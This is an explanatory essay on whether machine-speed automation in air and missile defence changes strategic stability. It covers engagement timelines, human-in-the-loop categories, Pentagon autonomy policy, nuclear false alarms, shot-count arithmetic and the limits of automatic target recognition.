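# Whether machine-speed automation in air and missile defence changes strategic stability

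## Air defence, automation and strategic stability

Air and missile defence uses sensors, command systems and interceptors to stop aircraft, drones and missiles before they reach their targets. Crews have only seconds or minutes to act, and computers have helped them since the Cold War. Software now tracks incoming objects, sorts them, recommends which to shoot at and, in some settings, fires. Does saving seconds in this process affect the chance of war between major powers?

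In much of air defence, machine-speed automation doesn't seem to change strategic stability. If a frigate's crew stops an anti-ship missile two seconds sooner, the frigate is safer and no foreign government has reason to rethink its nuclear forces. But similar radars, software and interceptors also guard bases, cities and whole countries, and at that scale they can affect rivals' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The effect on stability therefore depends on what the defence protects and which decision automation shortens.

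### One engagement from detection to assessment

A defence needs sensors to find and follow the threat, interceptors to stop it, and command posts to connect them. The interceptor is usually a missile, though a gun, a laser or a jammer can do the job. Van Hooft and Boswinkel (2021) note in *Surviving the Deadly Skies*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, that human operators and automated units both process the sensor data and send commands to the launchers. This mix has long been common, but systems differ in which steps they assign to humans and which they automate.

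Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, describes the steps for US Navy warships. If a cruise missile is heading towards a destroyer, the crew may already know from intelligence that an attack is likely, and with what weapons, but such warning often lacks exact positions. Detection itself begins when a radar on the ship, or on another ship or aircraft that shares its data, picks up a reflection from the missile.

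A single radar reflection gives little information about an object, so the computer has to work out which reflections come from the same object and use them to estimate its position, speed and heading. The result is called a track, which holds all the system's information about that object. Tracking goes wrong when targets fly close together or manoeuvre without warning, or when two sensors give slightly different positions for them. A lost or confused track delays the defence, because the crew may have to identify the target again and restart the engagement.

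The next step is identification, which means establishing whether an object is an aircraft, a missile or debris, what type of missile it is, and whose it is. Automatic target recognition software classifies an object from its sensor signature. Defence against ballistic missiles also requires discrimination, which means telling a warhead from the decoys and debris that travel with it. On a warship, much of this runs on "doctrine", a stored set of rules that specify, given the likely enemy, what further evidence the system needs before it can classify a track as hostile. The quality of those rules matters as much as their speed, because a commercial airliner and an attacking aircraft can both be fast objects on a closing course.

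The system then identifies which weapons could defeat the target and chooses among them based on remaining stock and likely effect. It has to predict the target's path because the interceptor needs time to reach it. This requires a more precise track than surveillance does, so the radar must devote more of its capacity to the target. When several missiles are inbound, the software also schedules launchers and radars, and revises the schedule whenever a new target appears.

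Authorisation is permission to fire. A person can give it for each engagement, or commanders can give it in advance by setting limits within which the machine may fire, which is called delegation. Decision latency is the time spent identifying the target, choosing a response and authorising fire. The engagement timeline is the whole period from first detection to interception. The distinction matters because software can cut decision latency considerably without shortening the interceptor's flight time.

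Once a person or an automated system has authorised the shot, the ship's computer gives the missile a common clock and set of coordinates and ignites the motor. Depending on its type, the missile may need target updates or steering commands in flight until its own seeker finds the target and guides it in. The crew can save its remaining interceptors for other targets if the sensors then confirm a kill, but may have to fire again if they can't.

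How much another shot is worth can be put in numbers. Bath gives a simplified formula for the chance of destroying every missile in a raid of N missiles, where each of L layers of defence stops any given missile with probability p:

P = [1 − (1 − p)^L]^N

If each layer has a 70 per cent chance of destroying each incoming missile, one layer stops a whole raid of five about 17 per cent of the time. Two layers raise that to 62 per cent and three to 87 per cent. Deciding earlier can improve these odds, but only if it leaves enough time for another layer to fire. The calculation assumes that each layer succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is optimistic because a decoy that fools one radar-guided missile may well fool the next. Bath's remedy is to use different technologies in different layers, for instance missiles backed by jamming.

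### Machines that decide and people who watch

Writers on the subject use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" loosely, and the meanings overlap. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reserves "automatic" for a system that responds mechanically to an input by following a fixed procedure. An example from air defence is an interceptor's proximity fuse, which sets off the warhead when the target is near enough. An automated system handles more variety but still follows set rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. Warship doctrine that labels a track hostile when it meets listed conditions is automated in this sense. An autonomous system, in the definition SIPRI takes from the US Defense Science Board, can develop and choose among courses of action based on its own picture of the situation. A defence that devised its own way to spread interceptors across a raid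 nobody had planned for would be autonomous, and current scheduling software has part of this ability. SIPRI acknowledges that specialists dispute these boundaries and that real systems are hard to classify. Some experts regard autonomy as just a more complex form of automation.

None of this settles what the people are doing. For that the usual terms are a human in, on or out of the loop:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. Patriot, the American ground-based missile system, works this way in its semi-automatic mode, when the software recommends a launch and an operator makes it.
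- With a human on the loop, the machine engages by itself and a person can stop it. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that is many warships' last protection against missiles, can search, track and fire without further orders once the crew has set it to do so, while an operator keeps the means to halt it.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody has a part in the individual engagement. SIPRI reports that missile defences generally had a "pre-authorized" mode for attacks too quick for people to respond to. The human decision then lies in turning the mode on.

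Both Patriot and Phalanx can run with more or less human involvement, so the label describes how the weapon is used as well as the weapon itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) makes the same point using attack drones that could carry out a whole mission alone but whose operators reportedly still make the final decision. A rival can't tell from inspecting the hardware which mode its owner will choose in a war, which makes it harder to judge how the defences will behave in a crisis.

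The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised weapons, which a person can interrupt before the damage becomes unacceptable, are a subset of autonomous weapons. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. However, the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 text.

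The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by who selects the target, while the Defense Science Board defines autonomy by how the machine reasons. Phalanx, when firing by itself under supervision, is therefore an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense, although its software follows fairly simple rules. The claim that "air defence is already autonomous" can be true under the first definition and false under the second, and a fair amount of disagreement about what is new results from this difference.

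Under the directive, new autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives that review for operator-supervised systems that protect crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided the targets are materiel and not people. The department therefore treats local air defence as the familiar case for letting a machine fire. The wording may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

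### Strategic stability and the ability to hit back

The idea of strategic stability took shape after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. As Carnegie Moscow Center recounts, it meant at first that neither superpower had any inducement to launch a nuclear attack. Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms talks, later counted three broad uses of the term. The narrowest, which the Carnegie Endowment (2013) sets out, is the most useful for a question about interceptors. It covers both crisis stability, which is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, and arms-race stability, which is the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force.

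The two parts of strategic stability operate on different timescales. Pressure to strike first builds over hours or days during a confrontation. An arms race takes years, and planners can drive one in peacetime because of what they expect an opponent's system to be able to do in a decade.

Strategic stability rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it can retaliate has no need to fire early, and its opponent has nothing to gain by attacking. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied for that assurance on missiles in hardened silos, bombers, and submarines that are hard to find. *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (Van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs, 2022) defines a crisis as stable when each side believes it could still retaliate later even if it doesn't respond at once. A government that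 stops believing this faces what strategists call use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

Missile defences can alarm an opponent by threatening its ability to retaliate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 200 warheads and fears that a surprise attack would destroy 180 of them. Interceptors that would be hopeless against 200 warheads might stop a good share of the remaining 20. The state could therefore see its opponent's defences as part of a plan to strike first, whatever the opponent intends. Because this effect depends on the state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, the defences can cause it without working very well.

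If a government fears that missile defences could stop its retaliation, it can add weapons or build kinds that get past the defences. For thirty years, Moscow considered the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences, the "cornerstone of strategic stability". When the United States withdrew in 2002, Russia responded by developing strategic weapons meant to overcome missile defences (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). A government can also plan to launch before incoming warheads land, which protects its ability to retaliate but leaves less time to decide.

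Not everyone accepts a definition based so heavily on retaliation. Pollack, in a 2017 talk to physicists, uses "first-strike stability" as another name for crisis stability. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) treats it as only a subset of crisis stability, concerned with whether a state can technically field a force that survives an attack. The author gives more weight to any first use of nuclear weapons, arguing that limited use is now more likely than an attempt to disarm an opponent in a single strike. The choice of definition affects how one assesses defences. A modest defence would do little against hundreds of warheads but could stop a strike of two or three, so it matters more when limited use is the greater concern.

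### The operator's seconds and the leader's minutes

People discussing "machine speed" often conflate two very different decisions made under time pressure. An operator deciding whether to fire an interceptor must judge whether an object threatens the ship or base, and may have a minute or two against a low-flying cruise missile, sometimes only seconds. A national leader warned of incoming nuclear missiles must judge whether the attack is real, and could start a nuclear war by retaliating against a false alarm. The missiles take up to half an hour to arrive from another continent and less from a submarine offshore, and detection and reporting use up part of that time.

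The known false alarms concern the time a leader has to respond to a reported attack, and SIPRI describes three of them. On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike after a simulated attack somehow got into the live warning display. Officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no sign of an attack, and cancelled the alert. In June 1980 the displays showed missile counts that kept changing, and investigators later traced the fault to one computer chip. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The supervising officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, could not establish whether they were real but reported a false alarm, partly because he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles.

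In each case, people caught the error by checking the warning against raw data or common sense, which takes minutes. An operator with eight seconds can do almost none of this. Mistakes in air defence and nuclear launch also have different consequences. An interceptor fired at a false track usually just wastes a missile, although misidentifying an airliner can kill everyone aboard. A nuclear launch on a false warning can't be recalled.

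Governments have treated missile defence and nuclear launch decisions differently. SIPRI finds that American and Soviet policymakers kept people in charge of nuclear launch decisions and considered automating command only where people would be physically unable to act. One such case was missile defence, which is why it has pre-authorised modes. The other was an attack that killed the leadership. The Soviet Union prepared for this by deploying Perimetr, known in the West as the Dead Hand, in 1985. If someone had switched the system on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and the link to the General Staff was lost, Perimetr would pass launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, leaving the final step to a person.

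Automation can also give leaders more time to decide. Both superpowers automated attack detection so that radar information would reach decision-makers sooner. Firing interceptors faster does not directly give a leader more time, though a leader who trusts the defence might feel able to wait. The worry is how a rival country responds. Van Hooft and colleagues write that missile defence may, among other effects, push a rival to adopt a launch-under-attack posture, in which it fires its missiles while the attack is still in the air. The rival's leader would then have lost the option of waiting to see whether a warning was true, while the defending country's interceptor crews would have gained seconds.

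## What sets the engagement timeline, and what automation can shorten

How many seconds an interceptor crew can gain, and how much those seconds matter, depends on the rest of the engagement timeline, much of which is set by physics. The target has to come into view, it closes at its own speed, and the interceptor needs time to reach it. Software can't change any of this once an attack has begun, so it can save time only by reducing decision latency.

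In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne divided the defence of US warships into three jobs: detect, control and engage. Automation mostly speeds up control. Ousborne warned that improving only one of the three would be inadequate, and the arithmetic of a single engagement supports this.

### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them. A missile skimming the waves therefore stays hidden from a ship's radar until it is quite close. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs to Defend Against Anti-Ship*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the standard formula, here with its constant rounded:

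d = 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

Here d is the distance in kilometres at which the missile comes into view, and h1 and h2 are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. A ship's radar 20 m above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 27.6 km. However fast the ship's computers are, they can't react to the missile until it comes within that distance, unless another sensor has reported it.

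The defender can extend the radar horizon by raising the radar. From an aircraft at 3,000 m, the horizon for the same missile is about 235 km, though the radar must also be powerful enough to detect such a small target at that distance. In a study of how to defend the whole country against cruise missiles, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) called radar range "the most significant factor" in how well such a defence would work, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021). Attackers can shorten the defender's warning time by flying lower and faster. Smith compared 19 anti-ship missiles and concluded that they succeed this way, with help from jamming and decoys.

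### How much time each threat leaves

Smith's figures for cruise missiles are for a radar 17 m above the sea. An Exocet, a widely used French anti-ship missile, flies at Mach 0.9 about 3 m above the water, so it comes into view at 24 km and reaches the ship in about 79 seconds. An air-launched Sunburn, a Russian missile, comes into view at the same distance but flies at Mach 3 and reaches the ship in about 24 seconds. An old Silkworm cruising at 100 m comes into view at 58 km, which gives the crew more than three and a half minutes.

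Over land, heavy civilian air traffic makes the defender's task harder. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* notes that crews would have to positively identify a target as a threat before firing. It warns that any delay in doing so would badly weaken the defence, and that even advanced battle-management software might struggle to respond in time.

Ballistic missiles climb high above the horizon, so radars and satellites can usually see them much earlier than low-flying missiles. An intercontinental flight lasts about 30 minutes, according to a CBO figure in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The CBO’s Missile Defense*, and missiles of shorter range leave far less time. A defender trying to hit any of them in the boost phase, while the engines still burn, has only the first few minutes.

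On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, where American and Qatari crews were operating Patriot batteries. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said the American crews knew they would have about two minutes to succeed or fail. CENTCOM (2025), the US command for the region, announced that the batteries had defeated the attack without American or Qatari casualties, although Fox News reported a Qatari statement that one missile got through. Two minutes is Caine's round figure for the whole engagement, so it doesn't show how long anyone took to decide. The crews were also prepared, because they expected an attack and higher headquarters had already ordered them to point their launchers north.

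Hypersonic glide vehicles are launched by rocket, then glide and manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses* (White 2026), a report whose sponsors include makers of these weapons, describes an American one that can hit targets about 1,700 miles away "in a matter of minutes". The trip would take nearly half an hour at Mach 5 and about 14 minutes at Mach 10. A glide vehicle flies lower than a ballistic missile, so the defender may see only the end of its flight. If it glides at an altitude of 40 km, it crosses a ground radar's horizon roughly 800 km out, about four minutes away at Mach 10. Defenders want sensors in space because of this short warning, and CBO considers such sensors a likely requirement for any hypersonic defence, according to the Arms Control Association's *CBO Projects Skyrocketing Missile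 Defense Costs*.

Small drones fly slowly but are hard to detect. Van Hooft and Boswinkel point out that even cheap ones can fly low enough to evade most ground-based radars. A drone flying at 30 m/s leaves defenders 100 seconds if they detect it at 3 km, but only 17 seconds at 500 m. Better sensors would therefore help far more against them than faster approval.

| Threat | Speed and distance | Time left | Basis |
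|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 30 m/s, seen at 3 km | 100 seconds | Assumed values |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | Mach 0.9, seen at 24 km | 79 seconds | Smith |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | Mach 3, seen at 24 km | 24 seconds | Smith |
| Ballistic missiles at Al Udeid | Not stated | About 2 minutes | Caine |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | Mach 10, seen at 800 km | About 4 minutes | Assumed values |
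| Intercontinental ballistic missile | Whole flight | About 30 minutes | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

### One ship and one missile

These times limit how often a crew can shoot. Atkinson and Kress, in *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, observe that defenders may get only one chance against a rocket or mortar bomb, while drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles can leave time for several. When there is time for several, the crew can fire, check the result and fire again if necessary, a tactic called shoot-look-shoot. Each shot requires a decision, which adds latency every time.

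Suppose the target flies straight at the ship at speed v and the interceptor flies out at speed u. The radar detects the target at distance D, and the crew and its software take a time t to launch. By then the target has covered vt and is D − vt away. The two now close on each other at a combined speed of u + v, and they meet at a distance from the ship of

R = (D − vt)u/(u + v)

If the interceptor misses, R becomes the new D and the cycle repeats. The cycle stops when the next interception would fall inside the interceptor's minimum range. Smith gives this minimum as 1.5 km for the short-range missile on American destroyers, and the ship's guns engage anything closer.

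If the missile that comes into view at 27.6 km flies at 850 m/s, about Mach 2.5, it covers 8.5 km during a latency of ten seconds, the reaction time Smith assumes. An interceptor launched then at 1,000 m/s would meet it at 10.3 km. If that shot missed, the next interception would come at 1.0 km, which is too close, so the crew gets only one shot.

If software cuts the latency to three seconds, the crew gets three shots, with interceptions at 13.6, 6.0 and 1.8 km. If each shot has a 70 per cent chance of a kill, the missile gets past one shot 30 per cent of the time and past all three 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Saving seven seconds before each launch therefore makes the missile about eleven times less likely to get through.

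The same cut in latency, from ten seconds to three, does very little against a slower missile. At 250 m/s, a ten-second latency already allows five shots, and the missile gets through about 0.2 per cent of the time. A three-second latency would allow eight shots and reduce that risk to below 0.01 per cent, but few navies would pay much for the improvement when the ship was already safe from this missile.

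The number of shots goes up in whole steps, so the benefit of faster decisions does too. For the fast missile the steps are:

| Latency before each shot | Shots possible | Chance the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| More than 29 seconds | 0 | 100% |
| 9.3 to 29 seconds | 1 | 30% |
| 3.4 to 9.3 seconds | 2 | 9% |
| 0.9 to 3.4 seconds | 3 | 2.7% |
| Less than 0.9 seconds | 4 | 0.8% |

Saving time matters most near the threshold for another shot. Cutting the time from ten seconds to nine allows a second shot, but cutting it further to four gains nothing more, even though that saves five times as many seconds. A crew can't know in advance how near a threshold it will be, because that depends on what the enemy fires and how soon the radar detects it.

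The table also shows that the ship could fire only four shots even if decisions took no time, because the interceptor's flight would still take up the available time. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m would allow the same four shots with the original ten-second latency, if the ship had interceptors with enough range and some way to guide them beyond its horizon.

All this assumes a head-on approach, constant speeds, detection exactly at the horizon and instant knowledge of whether a shot has hit. Real interceptors start from rest and missiles weave, so the distances would differ and the defender could take fewer shots.

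Independence matters even more here, and it was already an optimistic assumption for Bath's layers of defence. *Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002) treats dependent shots as a separate problem. To see why, suppose that in the same example one missile in ten carries a jammer that defeats every interceptor of this type, and that the chance of a kill against the others is high enough to keep the overall chance on the first shot at 70 per cent. Three shots then let through 11 per cent of missiles instead of 2.7 per cent, so the extra shots that faster decisions allow are worth much less.

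A crew can also compensate for a delay by firing more interceptors at once. If it waits the full ten seconds and then fires three together, the simple assumptions give the same 2.7 per cent chance that all of them miss. But this uses three interceptors every time, while shoot-look-shoot uses about 1.4 on average because the first one usually works. So for a ship with full launchers, part of the benefit of faster software is that it saves missiles.

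### What software has actually saved

Some of the delay before launch doesn't come from people, so automating the approval won't shorten it. A radar has to detect an object several times before the computer can form a track, and Ousborne described improvements in signal processing that would cut the time this takes from several seconds to less than one. The interceptor and its launcher also need time to get ready. Software also can't speed up an identification when the evidence isn't available yet, for instance when an unknown aircraft has only just appeared and hasn't answered a radio call.

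Prediction can also help by letting the decision start earlier. In August 2024 a company tested its software at Camp Atterbury in Indiana, with an imaginary boundary around an aircraft hangar standing in for Taiwan's air defence identification zone. A company representative told Defense One (2024) that the software could estimate where even a highly manoeuvrable intruder was heading and give the operator about 30 seconds of lead time. This is the developer's own claim, but 30 seconds would be a lot in any of the engagements above.

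The best-documented recent timings come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, held in Las Vegas in 2025. The second experiment tested software that matches weapons to targets already identified. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working without it, with about the same accuracy. The third experiment, in September, dealt with longer plans, such as how to route a bomber and its supporting aircraft. People took around 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable. According to Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable.

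Air Force public affairs staff wrote both articles. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* cites a more cautious official, who said a two-week sprint left too little time to build in checks and balances. The software also had trouble with details such as how weather affects different guidance systems.

Even taken at face value, these figures measure the time for planning and weapon selection, not the time between recognising an incoming missile and firing at it. Ten seconds is very quick for a staff officer choosing among aircraft and bombs, but in the Mach 2.5 missile example it would leave no time for a second shot. At that speed ships rely on doctrine, which Ousborne wanted operators to set beforehand so they wouldn't have to react to each threat in real time.

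### Many targets at once

A serious attacker is unlikely to give a crew only one missile to deal with, and missiles with very different speeds can arrive together. Van Hooft and Boswinkel cite a possible Chinese attack that pairs a cruise missile flying at Mach 0.9 from 100 miles away with a glide vehicle flying at Mach 15 from 1,500 miles. Both would take between eight and nine minutes. Mach 15 is a high figure for that glide vehicle, but if it flew more slowly, the attacker could launch it earlier.

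Suppose eight of the slower missiles from the example, flying at 250 m/s, cross the ship's horizon together, and one operator has to approve every launch in turn. The last useful launch comes about 103 seconds after detection. At ten seconds per decision, the operator can approve ten launches. That allows one shot at each missile and at most two more at the survivors, so on average about one missile reaches the ship. At three seconds per decision, the operator can approve 34 launches, enough for at least four shots at each missile, and the chance that at least one of the eight gets through drops below 7 per cent.

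The same seven seconds made almost no difference when one of these missiles came alone. In a raid, each decision delays every decision queued behind it, so the operator's attention becomes the bottleneck. This is probably the strongest practical case for automating air defence. It applies to slow targets as well as fast ones, including the cheap drones that an attacker can afford to send in large numbers. The Pentagon has long reasoned this way, according to Breaking Defense (2024), which reported on an AI upgrade to a counter-drone command system. Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, promised operators a clear engagement plan they could act on with a single click.

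A newer system for defending Guam addresses the same problem across several services. Defence Connect's *Anduril demonstrates AI-powered Battle Manager during Valiant Shield 2026* describes software that shows the state of each weapon, the number of interceptors left and the possible engagements in one place. An operator who would otherwise collect that information from separate systems could save time on every target, even if a person still approved each shot.

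Even if software speeds up launch approval, interceptors may still have to wait for guidance. Many home in on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target, so the ship has to keep a beam on that target during the last part of the flight. Ousborne noted that many frigates, destroyers and amphibious ships had only a limited number of fire-control channels for this, and that enemies were learning to time their missiles to arrive together. If a ship can guide three interceptors at a time, approving eight launches at once leaves five waiting. Ousborne's remedy was new hardware, a radar that could switch its beam rapidly among several targets.

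The other limit is the number of interceptors on board. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of a kill, destroying eight missiles takes more than eleven interceptors on average, and a mixed attack may include drones that cost far less than the weapons used against them. White accepts that a capable and determined enemy can overwhelm a defence with numbers and tactics. Van Hooft and Boswinkel expect combined attacks to exhaust stocks of advanced interceptors quickly, after which reloading speed matters a great deal, provided reloads are available. Faster decisions can conserve interceptors, because a crew with time to check each result has less need to fire several at once.

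## How automatic target recognition works and where it fails

The calculations so far assume that the crew knows what it is shooting at. Automatic target recognition supplies much of that knowledge, but the time it saves doesn't help if it misidentifies the target. A modern processor can classify a radar return in a small fraction of a second. Collecting enough evidence to classify it correctly takes longer.

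### From echo to alarm

Automatic target recognition starts with sensor data. An infrared camera produces a picture, but a long-range radar often produces a much sparser range profile. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, 2026) explains that the radar data are divided into short cells along the line of sight, and the energy from each cell becomes one number. If a six-metre missile is nose-on to a radar with half-metre cells, its profile is a row of about twelve numbers, with peaks where parts such as the fins reflect strongly. Side-on, the same missile fills only one or two cells.

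Reducing an object to a one-dimensional profile loses information, and two different objects can produce similar profiles from some angles. A classifier is more accurate if it also has the target's angle to the radar, which the system must estimate from the track. In tests on ships and ground vehicles, Brient and colleagues found that adding the angle improved accuracy by about 7 per cent on average. A poor track can therefore make identification less accurate, as well as aim.

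Next the software extracts features, which are the measurements that help to tell one type of target from another. They might include the object's length, the spacing of its strongest reflections, its speed and its height. The software compares these with a library of known signatures, or feeds the return to a trained classifier, and gives each known type a score. Many classifiers turn the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

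p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw score for type k, and the sum runs over all the types on the software's list. If a cruise missile scores 5, a fighter 2 and an airliner 1, the missile's share is about 94 per cent. This share only compares the types on the list, although it looks like a probability. The shares for a drone of an unlisted type would also add up to 100 per cent, and one of them might well be high.

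In the last step, the software raises an alarm if the score for a hostile type exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer attackers but flags more innocent aircraft. The result can go to an operator's screen as a label with a confidence score, or directly to the fire-control system, where it becomes one of the conditions for firing.

### Stored templates and trained classifiers

In the older, template-based method, engineers store what each type of target looks like from many angles, and the software picks the closest match. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from China's National University of Defense Technology, notes that such methods stay close to the physics of radar reflection, which makes their results easier to interpret. An engineer can check which peaks in the radar return matched. But a change of angle, some noise or an unfamiliar setting can easily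 cause errors.

With machine learning, engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled returns, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit the labels. The network can learn patterns that nobody would have thought to write down, but it can also learn the wrong ones. Brient and colleagues got surprisingly high accuracy on one of their two sets of ship data, even though many of the ships were nearly the same size and shape. They suspect that the classifier had partly learned which angles each ship showed in the recordings. That shortcut would fail when a ship appeared on a different course.

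The two methods also differ in how they are updated. A new template is simply added to a library, while a network needs retraining and then testing, because new weights can change how it classifies old targets. Real systems mix the two. In October 2025, DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* described the US agency's plans for software used with its early-warning radars. The software has 37 algorithms and involves machine learning, and the agency wanted a classification database that its own staff could change without going back to the developer. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) claims that the company can use mission data to update the weights in the Navy's Aegis combat system in hours, where the manual process took weeks. The company makes Aegis, so it has an interest in that figure,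 but fast updates matter a great deal against an enemy who keeps changing weapons.

### The shortage of signatures

Both methods need examples of the target, which enemies don't provide. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Johnson (2022) writes that militaries have used AI with automatic target recognition since the 1970s, but the speed of target identification has improved only slowly because the databases of target signatures are so limited. Johnson hoped that generative adversarial networks could help. These pair one network that makes artificial data with another that tries to tell it from real data, which makes the artificial data increasingly realistic.

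Recent research supports the hope for synthetic data, but not for generating it with adversarial networks. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, point out that these networks need real measurements to learn from, and that earlier work found they couldn't improve images of target types missing from their training data, which is where a military most needs help.

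Camus and colleagues instead used physics to simulate radar images. They took three-dimensional models of ten military vehicles from the internet, calculated how radar waves would bounce off them, and trained classifiers only on the resulting images. They then tested the classifiers on real radar images of the same types of vehicle. Training on images from one simulator gave an accuracy of about 81 per cent, from another 86 per cent, and from both together almost 88 per cent. Most of the errors were understandable, such as mistaking 20 per cent of the T-72 tanks for the similar-looking T-62. The team got similar results in a blind test with other targets and another radar, which makes it less likely that they had tuned their method to one set of images.

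In a follow-up, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on a single graphics card. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, and when the simulation left out these reflections, accuracy fell to 78 per cent. Training on nine kinds of ground brought accuracy to 87 per cent.

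So, at least for this kind of target, a shortage of images no longer limits recognition, but a lack of knowledge about the target still does. Anyone can download a model of a T-72, but only the country that built a new warhead and its decoys is likely to have accurate models of them. The experiments also used detailed images of stationary vehicles, which a radar builds up as its aircraft or satellite moves. A crew facing a sea-skimming missile has far less information about its target, so these results are only indirect evidence for air defence.

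### Why half the alarms can be false

Even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose a defence is watching 10,000 friendly or civil tracks and 10 hostile ones. The software detects 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. It therefore raises 9.9 true alarms on average and 10 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is

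dH / (dH + fC) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 10) ≈ 50%

where d is the detection rate, H the number of hostile tracks, f the false-alarm rate and C the number of friendly or civil tracks. The classifier is right about 99.9 per cent of all tracks, yet an alarm is no better than a coin toss. Perfect detection would hardly help, because there would still be 10 false alarms for 10 true ones.

| Friendly or civil tracks | Hostile tracks | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are false |
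|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

The same software is much more trustworthy during a large raid, or once the authorities have closed the airspace, than on an ordinary day. The difficult case is a crisis before any shooting starts, when airliners are still flying and attackers are few or absent, but the crews expect an attack and may have lowered their thresholds. A confidence score of 94 per cent does not reflect these conditions unless the designers have built in how common each type of target is at the time.

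### Paying for another look

A second look would remove nearly all false alarms if it were independent of the first, but it rarely is. An airliner that is off its route with a broken transponder, for example, will seem just as suspicious two seconds later. If the defence requires a second alarm from an independent look with the same error rates, the 10 false alarms fall to 0.01 and 9.8 of the true ones remain. If half of the false alarms repeat, about a third of the alarms that survive the second look are false.

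In the more reliable of Brient and colleagues' two ship data sets, where angles were estimated from the ships' movements, accuracy rose from about 77 per cent with one range profile to about 90 per cent with a sequence of them. However, the profiles in each sequence weren't consecutive, so they covered a wider range of angles than a real target would show in a few seconds. A missile flying straight at a ship always presents its nose to the radar, so further looks average out some noise but add little new information.

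How much waiting weakens the defence depends on how close the crew is to losing a shot. In the earlier example, with a latency of three seconds before each launch, the crew can take three shots at the Mach 2.5 missile. It has to identify the missile only once, so a second look delays only the first launch. The look can last about 2.5 seconds before the crew loses a shot. A longer look leaves two shots and raises the chance that the missile gets through from 2.7 to 9 per cent. The crew doesn't lose another shot until the look has lasted about 18 seconds in total.

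A crew could use the seconds that faster software saves to check the target rather than to fire sooner. Whether it does so depends on the rules its commanders set, and a commander who worries more about losing the ship than about hitting an airliner will probably use the time to fire an extra shot.

### Decoys and closely spaced objects

Ballistic missiles pose a different difficulty because the attacker can design objects to fool the classifier. After its engines burn out, a long-range missile can release light decoys along with its warhead. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, explains that there is no air in space to slow light objects down, so they follow the same path as a heavy warhead. The defence therefore can't tell them apart by their motion. Wright calls the problem unsolved after decades of work, even though this phase of the flight lasts for tens of minutes. The defence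 has time but lacks a measurement that differs between warhead and decoy, so quicker decisions won't help much.

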